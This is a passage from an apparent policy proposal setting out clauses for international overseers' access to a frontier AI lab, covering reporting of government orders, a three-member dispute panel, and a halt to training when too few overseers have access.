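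4. **What the lab must do.** It grants access within 24 hours of a request. It also tells the authority within 24 hours about any government order or request that could limit access. Each week its chief executive signs a statement that there has been no other such order or request, and a missing statement counts as a loss of access for every member.

5. **How disputes are settled.** A panel of three decides within seven days. The host chooses one panellist, the other states choose another, and both sides agree on the third before the lab opens. The panel may see secret evidence against a member.

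6. **What happens in the meantime.** The member keeps supervised access until the panel decides. If the host shows the third panellist evidence of an immediate threat, her alternate takes over at once. If fewer than six members have had access for 72 hours because of the host or the lab, training stops at the next checkpoint and the lab releases nothing new.

The weekly statement exists because members may not know that the government has contacted the lab. Hoefer noted that even the June order to Anthropic was still unpublished three days later. A chief executive could lie in the statement, but lying is riskier than keeping quiet.

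The short deadlines matter because the authority has to act during training. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, a fifth of a 90-day run. Under this clause, the lab could train without enough overseers for only three days, plus the time to the next checkpoint. The United States would probably object most to letting a member keep her access during a dispute, since she might be the spy it was worried about. Supervision limits what she could take in seven days, and the exception for immediate threats covers the worst cases. If the United States still objected, her alternate could replace her during any dispute, as long as the host had already cleared the alternate and could not object to both at once.
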